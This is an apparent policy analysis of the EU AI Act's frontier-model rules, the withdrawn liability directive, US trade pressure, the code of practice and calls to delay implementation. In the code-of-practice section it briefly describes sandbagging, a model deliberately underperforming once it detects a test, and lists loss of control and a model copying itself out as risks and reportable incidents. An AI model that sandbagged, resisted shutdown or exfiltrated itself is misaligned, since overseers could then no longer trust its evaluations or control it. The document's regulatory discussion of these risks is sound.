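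Injured people can still sue under the revised Product Liability Directive, which now includes software and doesn't require proof of fault. It covers only personal injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so it would do little for the rejected applicant. Manufacturers can also escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time of sale. That defence could help a frontier developer, since new models often have abilities that nobody found in testing.

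#### Reasons and objections

The Commission's official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text, and it reserved the right to propose something else. Parliament's record gives that reason some support. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the file made no progress until the AI Act was finished, and members disagreed in December 2024 about whether the EU needed the law. In May 2025 the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the lead committee to propose rejecting it.

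The timing was still odd. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the AI Liability Directive in Parliament, had published a timetable on 21 January that aimed for adoption by February 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), the Commission gave up on the proposal eight days into a six-week consultation that opened on 3 February. Poland, which then chaired the Council, had wanted to continue. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) calls the decision a surprise, though the directive was only one of 37 proposals on the list.

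*Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reports that the Commission added the directive to the list in the final version of the programme, after the criticism in Paris. American influence is therefore possible but not established, and the Commission had its own reasons, including the burden-reduction targets it had announced two weeks before. Frattone seems about right that the Americans may have influenced the decision but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* connects the decision with the technology industry's campaign for simpler rules, which is at least as plausible an explanation.

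Civil society groups objected in an open letter and asked for a strong liability framework. Critics quoted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", while people in the industry thought it could simplify a patchwork of AI rules. Frattone expects the withdrawal to hurt victims more than businesses. The directive would have helped companies only a little, because they would still have needed experts on each country's liability law. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

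#### Whether it concerned frontier developers

The Commission's draft of the directive would have affected frontier developers only indirectly. The disclosure orders applied to high-risk AI systems, so a company that sold hiring software would have been more likely to face one than the developer of the underlying model. The presumption of causation also covered other AI systems and could have helped someone harmed by a chatbot, but the claimant would still have had to prove fault.

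That might have changed, because in September 2024 Parliament's research service proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems. If legislators had agreed, injured people could have asked courts to order companies like OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose documents, and a failure to carry out the tests in Article 55 might have counted as evidence of fault. Frattone notes that courts can use duties under the AI Act as benchmarks in this way, and that the Act gives individuals few rights beyond getting an explanation and complaining to the authorities. The withdrawal therefore closed off one way in which people other than the AI Office might have helped to enforce the frontier tier's duties, though it left the duties themselves in place.

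### American objections in 2025

Ten days after the Paris summit, President Trump signed *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (Federal Register, 2025), a memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies in a discriminatory or disproportionate way. It doesn't mention the AI Act. Its main target is digital services taxes, which several countries charge on the revenue of large technology companies. It also criticizes rules for digital services, limits on data flows and levies on streaming, and it orders an inquiry into whether European rules lead American companies to restrict speech. The memorandum doesn't name the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act (a law that restrains the largest platforms), though a White House fact sheet issued with it names both.

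The wording is broad enough to cover the AI Act later. Trump told officials to consider any foreign practice that could make an American company "jeopardize its intellectual property". A developer could argue that this describes the AI Office's power to demand access to a model and its source code. A large fine under the Act could also count as a disproportionate penalty. The Commission usually answers such complaints by saying that its rules don't target any country.

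By March, members of the European Parliament who had helped write the AI Act feared that the Commission would water down parts of the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025). Their concern was prompted by the code of practice for general-purpose models, which was still in draft.

The most direct American intervention came a few weeks later. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code, according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. This time the target was clear, because the code has no purpose outside the AI Act and its section on risk mitigation concerns the frontier tier. Volpicelli and colleagues write that the rulebook "would compel" developers to meet stricter standards, which is an overstatement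 because the code is voluntary.

Reports differ on what the Americans asked for. Volpicelli and colleagues write that the Americans argued against adopting the code "in its current form". Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* says the mission called the code "excessively burdensome" and insisted on its withdrawal. PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Steps Up Pressure On EU Digital Laws* (2025) describes formal diplomatic notes that demanded changes to ease the requirements. The account by Volpicelli and colleagues, who broke the story, supports the view that the Americans asked for changes, a much smaller demand than withdrawal.

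A Commission spokesman confirmed receiving the letter, and the Commission made clear that it would go ahead with the code. It also played down any effect on the companies. An EU official told Euronews (2025) in May that American developers were still "very proactive" in the drafting and that their attitude had not changed with the administration. The statement is useful but not neutral, since the Commission needed those companies to sign. The code was published in July, though that does not show what changed between the drafts.

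#### The trade talks

By then the US had turned its attention to the platform laws. The US and the EU reached an outline trade deal in July 2025 and published a joint statement on 21 August. During the talks, the US wanted the EU's digital rules to count as non-tariff barriers, and this dispute helped delay the statement, according to a Financial Times report cited by Brussels Signal (2025).

In the final text, both sides promise to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) notes that the text omits the American demands on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and counts this as a win for the EU. The text doesn't mention the AI Act either. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) instead discusses AI in terms of purchases, saying the EU intends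 to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres.

Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said on the day that the digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks". The commitments did leave them out, though the two sides had evidently discussed them. The word "unjustified" does not settle which rules the sentence covers, because the Commission can maintain that all its rules are justified, while an American negotiator can cite the same sentence against any of them.

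### Threats of retaliation in 2026

The threats became more serious in 2026, but they had less to do with AI. In June, Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported a threat of 100% tariffs on EU countries planning new digital services taxes. On 21 July, 25 Republican members of Congress wrote to Trump urging him to act against European tech rules, particularly the Digital Markets Act (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They complained that the act might soon cover the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft but not those of European and Chinese rivals. If talks failed, they wanted Trump to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to unfair trade practices.

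Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He wrote that America was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". He named Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon as victims. The Commission had no immediate comment.

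Later American complaints had even less to do with AI. CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reports that in August Washington asked the EU to ease laws that hold large firms responsible for environmental and social harm in their supply chains. EUalive's *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners* describes a further tariff proposal in November over manufacturing overcapacity.

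The July dispute still matters for frontier models because the AI Act also imposes fines, and they would fall on some of the same companies. Google, for example, develops frontier models as well as running a search engine. Under the Act's 3% ceiling, a model developer with a worldwide turnover of €300 billion could be fined €9 billion, about ten times Google's fine in July. The Commission gained the power to impose such fines on 2 August 2026, nine days after Trump's announcement. Officials had just seen one fine set off a trade investigation, so they had an obvious reason to be careful with the next. It would be very hard to tell from outside whether such caution has slowed enforcement.

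Some people in Washington also want the AI Act added to the list of grievances. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act falls hardest on American firms because they are the main suppliers of both models and AI systems to the EU. She includes the duties on general-purpose models in this burden and warns that compliance costs and fines could make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China. She is right that the Act falls hardest on American firms, especially in the frontier tier, where nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. But the same compute threshold applies to every developer, including Mistral, and a rule is not discriminatory just because most of the developers it covers come from one country.

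American pressure may even have made concessions harder for the EU. Scott's *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) draws on workshops he ran on transatlantic digital policy. He describes Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point that hardened European politicians towards Washington, though he says the two sides were moving closer on AI governance at the time. European politicians who wanted lighter AI rules could still cite Draghi, but after Greenland it was awkward for them to be seen giving Trump what he wanted.

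## The code of practice and the companies that refused it

The US mission's letter in the spring of 2025 was one of many attempts to influence the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Article 55 leaves the choice of tests and safeguards open, so a weak code could have softened the frontier model rules without a vote in Parliament.

### Who wrote it, and how

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered the frontier tier, and their chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner; and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. The AI Office organised the work, and nearly 1,000 developers, academics, civil society groups and national authorities took part.

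The experts worked quickly, publishing drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until 15 January to comment, and admitted that more effort had gone into refining individual measures than into making the parts fit together. The final version was due on 2 May (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*) but came out on 10 July, only three weeks before the duties on developers began to apply (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The delay strengthened companies' requests for a grace period.

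The Commission formally confirmed the code on 1 August as an adequate way to show compliance, one day before those duties began.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) contains three measures on documentation. The third and longest chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments, which cover a model from development until after its release.

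A signatory starts by writing a framework for managing risk across all its models. The framework specifies when during development the company will run quick tests, for instance after a certain amount of training compute. It defines tiers of risk and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must then review the framework at least once a year.

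#### Four compulsory risks

Every signatory must assess four risks for each model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack much worse;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- cyber offence: the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
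- harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents and child sexual abuse material, but the company decides which of these risks its model poses at a systemic level.

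#### Testing the model

For each risk, the company works out scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

The chapter sets fairly demanding standards for the tests. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so testers must draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, for instance by giving it tools or training it further. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test. Where appropriate, testers get access to a version of the model with few or no safety features. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most of these evaluations.

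Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. This exception helps a company that releases a smaller version of an existing model, but it should rarely apply to a new flagship, since companies build flagships to score higher. The second exception applies if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

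#### Deciding whether to release

The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable by the criteria in its framework. These criteria include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which must lie beyond what the model can do. For biological weapons, the company might define one tier for a model that can explain textbook science and a higher one for a model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The company also adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or cancel the release.

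The biggest weakness is that the company chooses the criteria. A cautious developer and a reckless one could both follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions about very similar models. Because the AI Office sees the company's justification, it can challenge a lenient limit, but only if its staff can recognize one.

The company also largely chooses its own safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them.

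The security commitment requires a signatory to protect its model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model, against insiders and against outside teams of roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service could have far greater resources, and the company has to decide whether to plan for one. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. It also ends once the company publishes the weights.

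#### Reports, responsibility and incidents

By the time a company releases a model, it must give the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report includes the test results, any reports by outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the tests. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but must send an interim version at once.

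The public sees much less. Companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Outside researchers will therefore find it hard to compare companies' limits.

The eighth commitment covers who in the company is responsible for risk. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk management and the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products. Even this fairly ordinary governance requirement proved hard to interpret. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provided a legal analysis of the commitment and a detailed checklist for its first measure.

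Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The chapter turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
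| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A well-founded suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting period, so the company can't wait for proof.

### What changed between the drafts

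The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. Only the first four are compulsory in the final text. Automated AI research is now part of loss of control, which covers models that create or improve other models on their own. Discrimination is now one of the examples a company considers when it looks for further risks.

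Dropping discrimination as a systemic risk can be defended. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and a small program that ranks job applicants can discriminate just as badly as a frontier model. The Act's high-risk rules are supposed to deal with that program, so the defence depends on those rules, and their start date was soon challenged.

The code also became less precise. The second draft had key performance indicators alongside its commitments and measures, but the final safety chapter has none. It keeps a few fixed numbers, such as the reporting deadlines, but mostly uses words like "appropriate" and "adequate". This wording lets a company choose better methods as they appear, but makes it harder for the AI Office to show that the company has fallen short.

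The drafters kept the third draft's call for outside evaluation in the final code, even while the American government and much of the industry were pressing for a lighter one. In 2023, negotiators had dropped the Spanish plan's requirement for tests by vetted outsiders. The code brought back something close to that requirement for companies that sign.

### Complaints that industry had too much access

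In the spring of 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, argued that the large developers had privileged access to the drafting, while civil society groups had far fewer opportunities to influence it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) partly confirms this. It lists "provider workshops" as a separate channel for feedback, and only model providers could expect to benefit much from those.

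Consulting developers separately made sense because they know how long an evaluation takes and which security measures would stop their engineers from working. But they also had an interest in lenient rules, and the two groups were right to worry that the companies were helping to write the standard the AI Office would judge them by.

The effect of this access is much harder to show. The weaker provisions in the final code suit the industry, such as those that let companies choose their own risk limits and publish little information. But the companies didn't get rid of outside evaluators or the unredacted reports to the AI Office, and one of the largest companies disliked the code enough to refuse it.

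A member of the European Parliament made a narrower complaint about the transparency rules, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The member pointed out that the Act requires up-to-date information on the energy used by general-purpose models, including during their development, while the code seemed to ask for less. The ombudswoman asked the Commission for more clarity. A voluntary code can't remove a legal duty, but developers who follow the code may in practice be able to ignore that duty.

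### Meta's refusal and the charge of overreach

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*). He also made an economic objection, that the overreach would "throttle" frontier models in Europe (PYMNTS, *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*).

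The claim about uncertainty has some merit. According to the code's statement of objectives, following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could do everything in it and still face questions from the AI Office. The Commission's long explanation of the eighth commitment also suggests that companies found some measures hard to understand. But refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, because Meta still has to satisfy Article 55, which is vaguer than the code.

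The claim that the code goes beyond the Act is partly right. The code requires outside evaluators and free access for independent researchers after release, though similarly safe models are exempt. Article 55 mentions neither requirement. The code also bars companies from retaliating against researchers who publish their findings, provided the researchers follow certain rules. Other measures only fill in what the Act left open. For instance, the code sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm where the Act says "without undue delay", which is not a harsh reading.

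Even where the code goes further than the Act, overreach is an odd charge against a document that nobody has to sign. The charge would be fairer if the AI Office treated the code as a minimum for every company, including those that refuse it. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) gives some support to the worry that it might, since the Commission had said that the code would be the benchmark for showing compliance.

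Whether the code is too demanding also depends on what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with those that leading AI companies had voluntarily adopted. Where the two match, a company needs to do little extra testing, and the main new burden is having to show the results to a regulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Kaplan's statement didn't identify which safety measures he considered excessive, so it is hard to know how much Meta would have had to change its practices to comply with the chapter.

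### Who signed

Euronews counted 26 companies on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published on 1 August 2025. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI for one chapter. The shorter list matters little for frontier models because all the large developers stayed on it. Accexible, which was still listed in April 2026, was one of the companies removed.

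| Developer | Transparency and copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed |

Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed all three chapters. Two years earlier, they had been the start-ups most closely associated with the campaign to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the Act.

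Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote at the end of July 2025 that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. The concern about approvals may refer to the safety chapter, since a company has to finish its risk assessment before release. The other two concerns apply at least as much to the code's copyright and documentation requirements as to its safety chapter.

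xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, separated the issues more sharply. It signed the safety chapter and rejected the other two, saying that the code's copyright provisions were clearly overreach and that parts of the code would harm innovation. If the frontier model rules had been the main problem for American developers, xAI would have done the reverse. Its decision suggests that companies can object strongly to EU regulation and still find the duties on dangerous capabilities tolerable. Signing is cheap compared with complying, though, so this is evidence about what xAI was willing to accept in public and not about how carefully it tests its models.

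No Chinese developer appears on the September 2026 list. The Act applies to Chinese companies that put models on the EU market, as it does to American ones, so they too must show compliance in some other way. It is unclear whether they object to the code or see little benefit in signing. The Commission may have less influence over a company that gives away its weights and earns little in Europe, because it has less business there to lose.

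Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta's refusal to sign is fairly good evidence against that accusation, as long as the company doesn't suffer for it.

### What refusal changes in law

Refusing the code does not remove any of a company's duties under Articles 53 and 55, but the company must show in another way that it has met them.

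For signatories, the European Commission will focus on whether they follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Officials can check a company's documents against the ten commitments. Meta, which did not sign, has to design its own method and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. It could argue, for example, that its own safety team can test a model as well as an outsider could. It might win that argument, because Article 55 doesn't require outside evaluators, but it won't know until the AI Office has reviewed the evidence.

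In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company that has not signed the code compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. Bertuzzi writes that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The difference in fines follows from the Act's rule on commitments under a code.

xAI is in the same position as Meta on transparency and copyright, but can rely on the code for the frontier model rules.

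### What refusal has cost Meta so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the refusal has significantly harmed Meta. Harm was unlikely in the first year because the Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026. Meta's models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

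Meta's newer models don't have that protection. It released the first Muse Spark in April 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 in September and Muse Wonder in October. Meta says that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, which would place it among the models the top tier is meant to cover. If Muse Wonder is in the top tier, Meta owes the same documentation, testing and incident reports whether or not it publishes the model's weights, because the open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026), published a month later, says Meta's obligations under the Act depend on whether it publishes the weights, which is misleading for a frontier model.

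Meta has also stayed in the European market. It launched its Muse agent, an assistant that carries out tasks across a user's accounts, in the EU on 7 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). That was about three months after the agent's first release. The AI Act may partly explain the gap, but an assistant that reads people's email also raises data protection questions, and companies often release products in one region at a time.

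Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission's first known questions about safety incidents under its new powers went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had signed the code, but that didn't keep them from scrutiny. The Commission questioned them because of incidents involving their models, so this doesn't show that it treats Meta gently.

Meta has also become more selective in its objections. In July 2026 it signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, separate from the one it had refused (PPC Land, 2026). It complained about regulatory complexity when it signed, but it accepted a compliance route that the Commission had endorsed.

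Meta could still face a fine of up to about $6.8 billion. The Act caps fines at 3% of annual turnover, and PPC Land puts Meta's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $56.31 billion, the rate used for this estimate. Refusing the code is no offence, so the Commission would have to show that Meta had broken the Act itself, but Meta could not then cite commitments under the code to seek a lower fine.

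## The calls to "stop the clock" in 2025

While the drafters were still finishing the code of practice, several governments and many companies asked the EU to postpone the parts of the AI Act that did not yet apply. They called this "stopping the clock", a phrase borrowed from an earlier EU decision to delay its rules on corporate sustainability reporting. Some wanted to delay the duties on model developers as well as the rules for high-risk systems. In November, France and Germany backed a delay only for the high-risk rules.

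| Date in 2025 | Who asked | What they wanted to delay | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Poland | Duties for which standards or similar tools were missing | Until the tools were ready |
| 6 June | Czechia | Everything not yet in force | Two years |
| June | CCIA Europe | Duties on model developers | Until the guidance was final, plus time to comply |
| Late June | Sweden | The Act's implementation, because standards were missing | Unspecified |
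| 30 June | Start-ups and investors | The Act's rollout | Until the law was clear |
| Early July | EU AI Champions Initiative | High-risk duties and duties on model developers | Two years |
| 16 September | Mario Draghi | High-risk duties | Until the drawbacks were better understood |
| 18 November | France and Germany | High-risk duties | One year |

### Governments in June

Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, put the idea on the ministers' agenda. Its note, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025), lists suggestions that the Polish government had collected from businesses and others. One is to postpone technology laws when "compliance tools like standards are not available", with the AI Act as an example. Poland had discussed simplification in April at a round table with Commission officials and industry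 groups, including DIGITALEUROPE and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

Ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalirek, proposed a two-year delay to every part of the Act not yet in place. The frontier model rules would then have started in August 2027 and most high-risk duties in August 2028. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, supported simpler rules but said the aim was to synchronise the clocks, not to stop them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, would not rule out postponing "some parts" of the Act if standards and guidelines were late.

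Dariusz Standerski, the Polish deputy digital minister, explained his government's position a few days later to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He opposed an unconditional pause, but thought a delay to the model rules should be possible if the code of practice wasn't ready by August. Since there was no time to change the law, he suggested an informal deal in which the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to apply those rules. This would have helped developers little, because the Commission enforces the model rules and could not fine anyone until August 2026. Bertuzzi also reports that the Commission's internal discussions about a delay had covered only the high-risk rules.

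Poland later asked for a much smaller change. CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems* describes a Polish paper that proposed suspending penalties under Article 99 for six to twelve months while national authorities continued to supervise companies. The suspension would not have affected fines for model developers, which come under Article 101.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He raised it at a summit in late June. According to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*, he had told the Swedish parliament that the Act was an example of confusing EU regulation because it was coming into force without common standards. In July he wrote to Ursula von der Leyen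 asking for a grace period.

### The industry letters

The European arm of CCIA, the American trade group, focused on the model rules. On 5 June it told the Commission that the August deadline left too little time because the code and other guidance were still missing. Later that month it called for a pause "to get the Act right", according to a Reuters story on KFGO. The US Chamber of Commerce backed the Polish plan for broader reasons. Helzer and Torres (2025), who work there, complained of overly broad language and unclear obligations. A delay would not fix either problem unless legislators also rewrote the law.

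On 30 June, dozens of start-ups and investors asked the EU to pause the Act's rollout. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) lists Synthesia and Lovable among the signatories. According to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), the group wanted the pause to last until the law was clear, and they too pointed to the delayed code of practice.

The best-known demand came a few days later from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The group had launched at the Paris summit in February. About fifty companies and associations, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, signed its open letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. The signatories urged the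 Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before "key obligations" took effect.

The letter called for a pause on both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties on general-purpose models due in August 2025, with no exception for models with systemic risk. If the EU had agreed, the frontier model rules would still not apply in December 2026, and the Commission would have had no Article 55 duties to enforce when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

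The signatories wanted the two-year delay to let companies prepare and to allow "further simplification of the new rules". They included the duties on general-purpose AI models because the code of practice had not yet appeared. It came out on 10 July, about a week after the letter.

Most of the signatories are companies in other industries that use AI, including an airline, a supermarket chain and a sugar producer. The model rules would affect them mainly through their suppliers. Mistral was the clearest exception. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter, and by 1 August the company had also signed all three chapters of the code. A company can consistently prefer a later deadline and still take the easiest route to compliance if the deadline stays. But Mistral's acceptance of the safety chapter, about a month after asking for a two-year delay, makes it harder to argue that the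 frontier model rules were unworkable in 2025.

Some in the industry asked for less. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, requests extra time beyond 2 August for developers that sign the code. The EU had planned to publish the code three months before the duties began, but published it only about three weeks before. The complaint is fair, but it supports a delay of a few months at most.

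### The missing standards

The strongest practical argument for a delay concerned the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee, JTC 21. Companies, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs from more than 20 countries take part. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) lists five basic standards: a framework for trustworthy AI, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Others cover topics such as datasets and bias.

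The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. (Press reports, including *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025), often gave August 2025.) In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to begin. In September 2025 the committee expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. That would make them well over a year late, and companies might not see them until after they had to comply.

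The Council of the EU document attributes the delay to technical complexity, the need for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, adds that the EU was asking for standards in areas with no established state of the art. A committee can't easily agree on the best way to test for something when there is no established way to test for it.

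Companies can legally comply without a standard, but it is much harder. For example, the Act requires software for sorting CVs to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without a standard, a small company selling such software has to decide how to measure accuracy, how many errors are acceptable, how to check whether the software treats men and women differently, and which records would satisfy an inspector. An authority could reject any of these choices after the product is on sale. If a standard with different methods is then published, the company must redo the work or defend its approach. Without a standard, makers of biometric systems would also need an outside assessment.

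The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* counts 45 necessary standards, of which CEN and CENELEC had published 15 by October 2025. The alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted the high-risk duties to apply no earlier than August 2027, and only once all the relevant standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing AI systems) had been ready for six months.

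That second condition could have postponed the duties indefinitely. Standerski had warned in June that a postponement might let industry delay its work on the standards, and companies sit on the committee that writes them. A delay with a fixed end date would reduce this risk. Robert Kilian, whose interviews with 23 organisations documented how hard it was to prepare for the standards, signed the July letter for the German AI Association.

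CEN and CENELEC sped up their work while the original dates still stood. In October, they announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. If the public consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. Companies would get their standards sooner, but the first editions might contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out.

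#### Whether the argument applies to frontier models

The argument hardly applies to frontier models, because their developers received the final code of practice on 10 July, followed by the Commission's guidelines. Before 10 July, they could fairly say that their guidance was missing too, though they had seen a third draft of the code in March and many had helped to shape it.

A developer that still wanted a two-year delay in August 2025 therefore needed a different argument, such as that the tests were too expensive or the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold too low. These objections concern the content of the frontier model rules, and a delay alone would not resolve them.

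### The Commission's refusal and its limits

On 4 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the calls for delay, saying there would be no stopped clock, no grace period and no pause (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). He explained that Parliament and the Council had adopted the deadlines in law and that the Commission had to enforce them.

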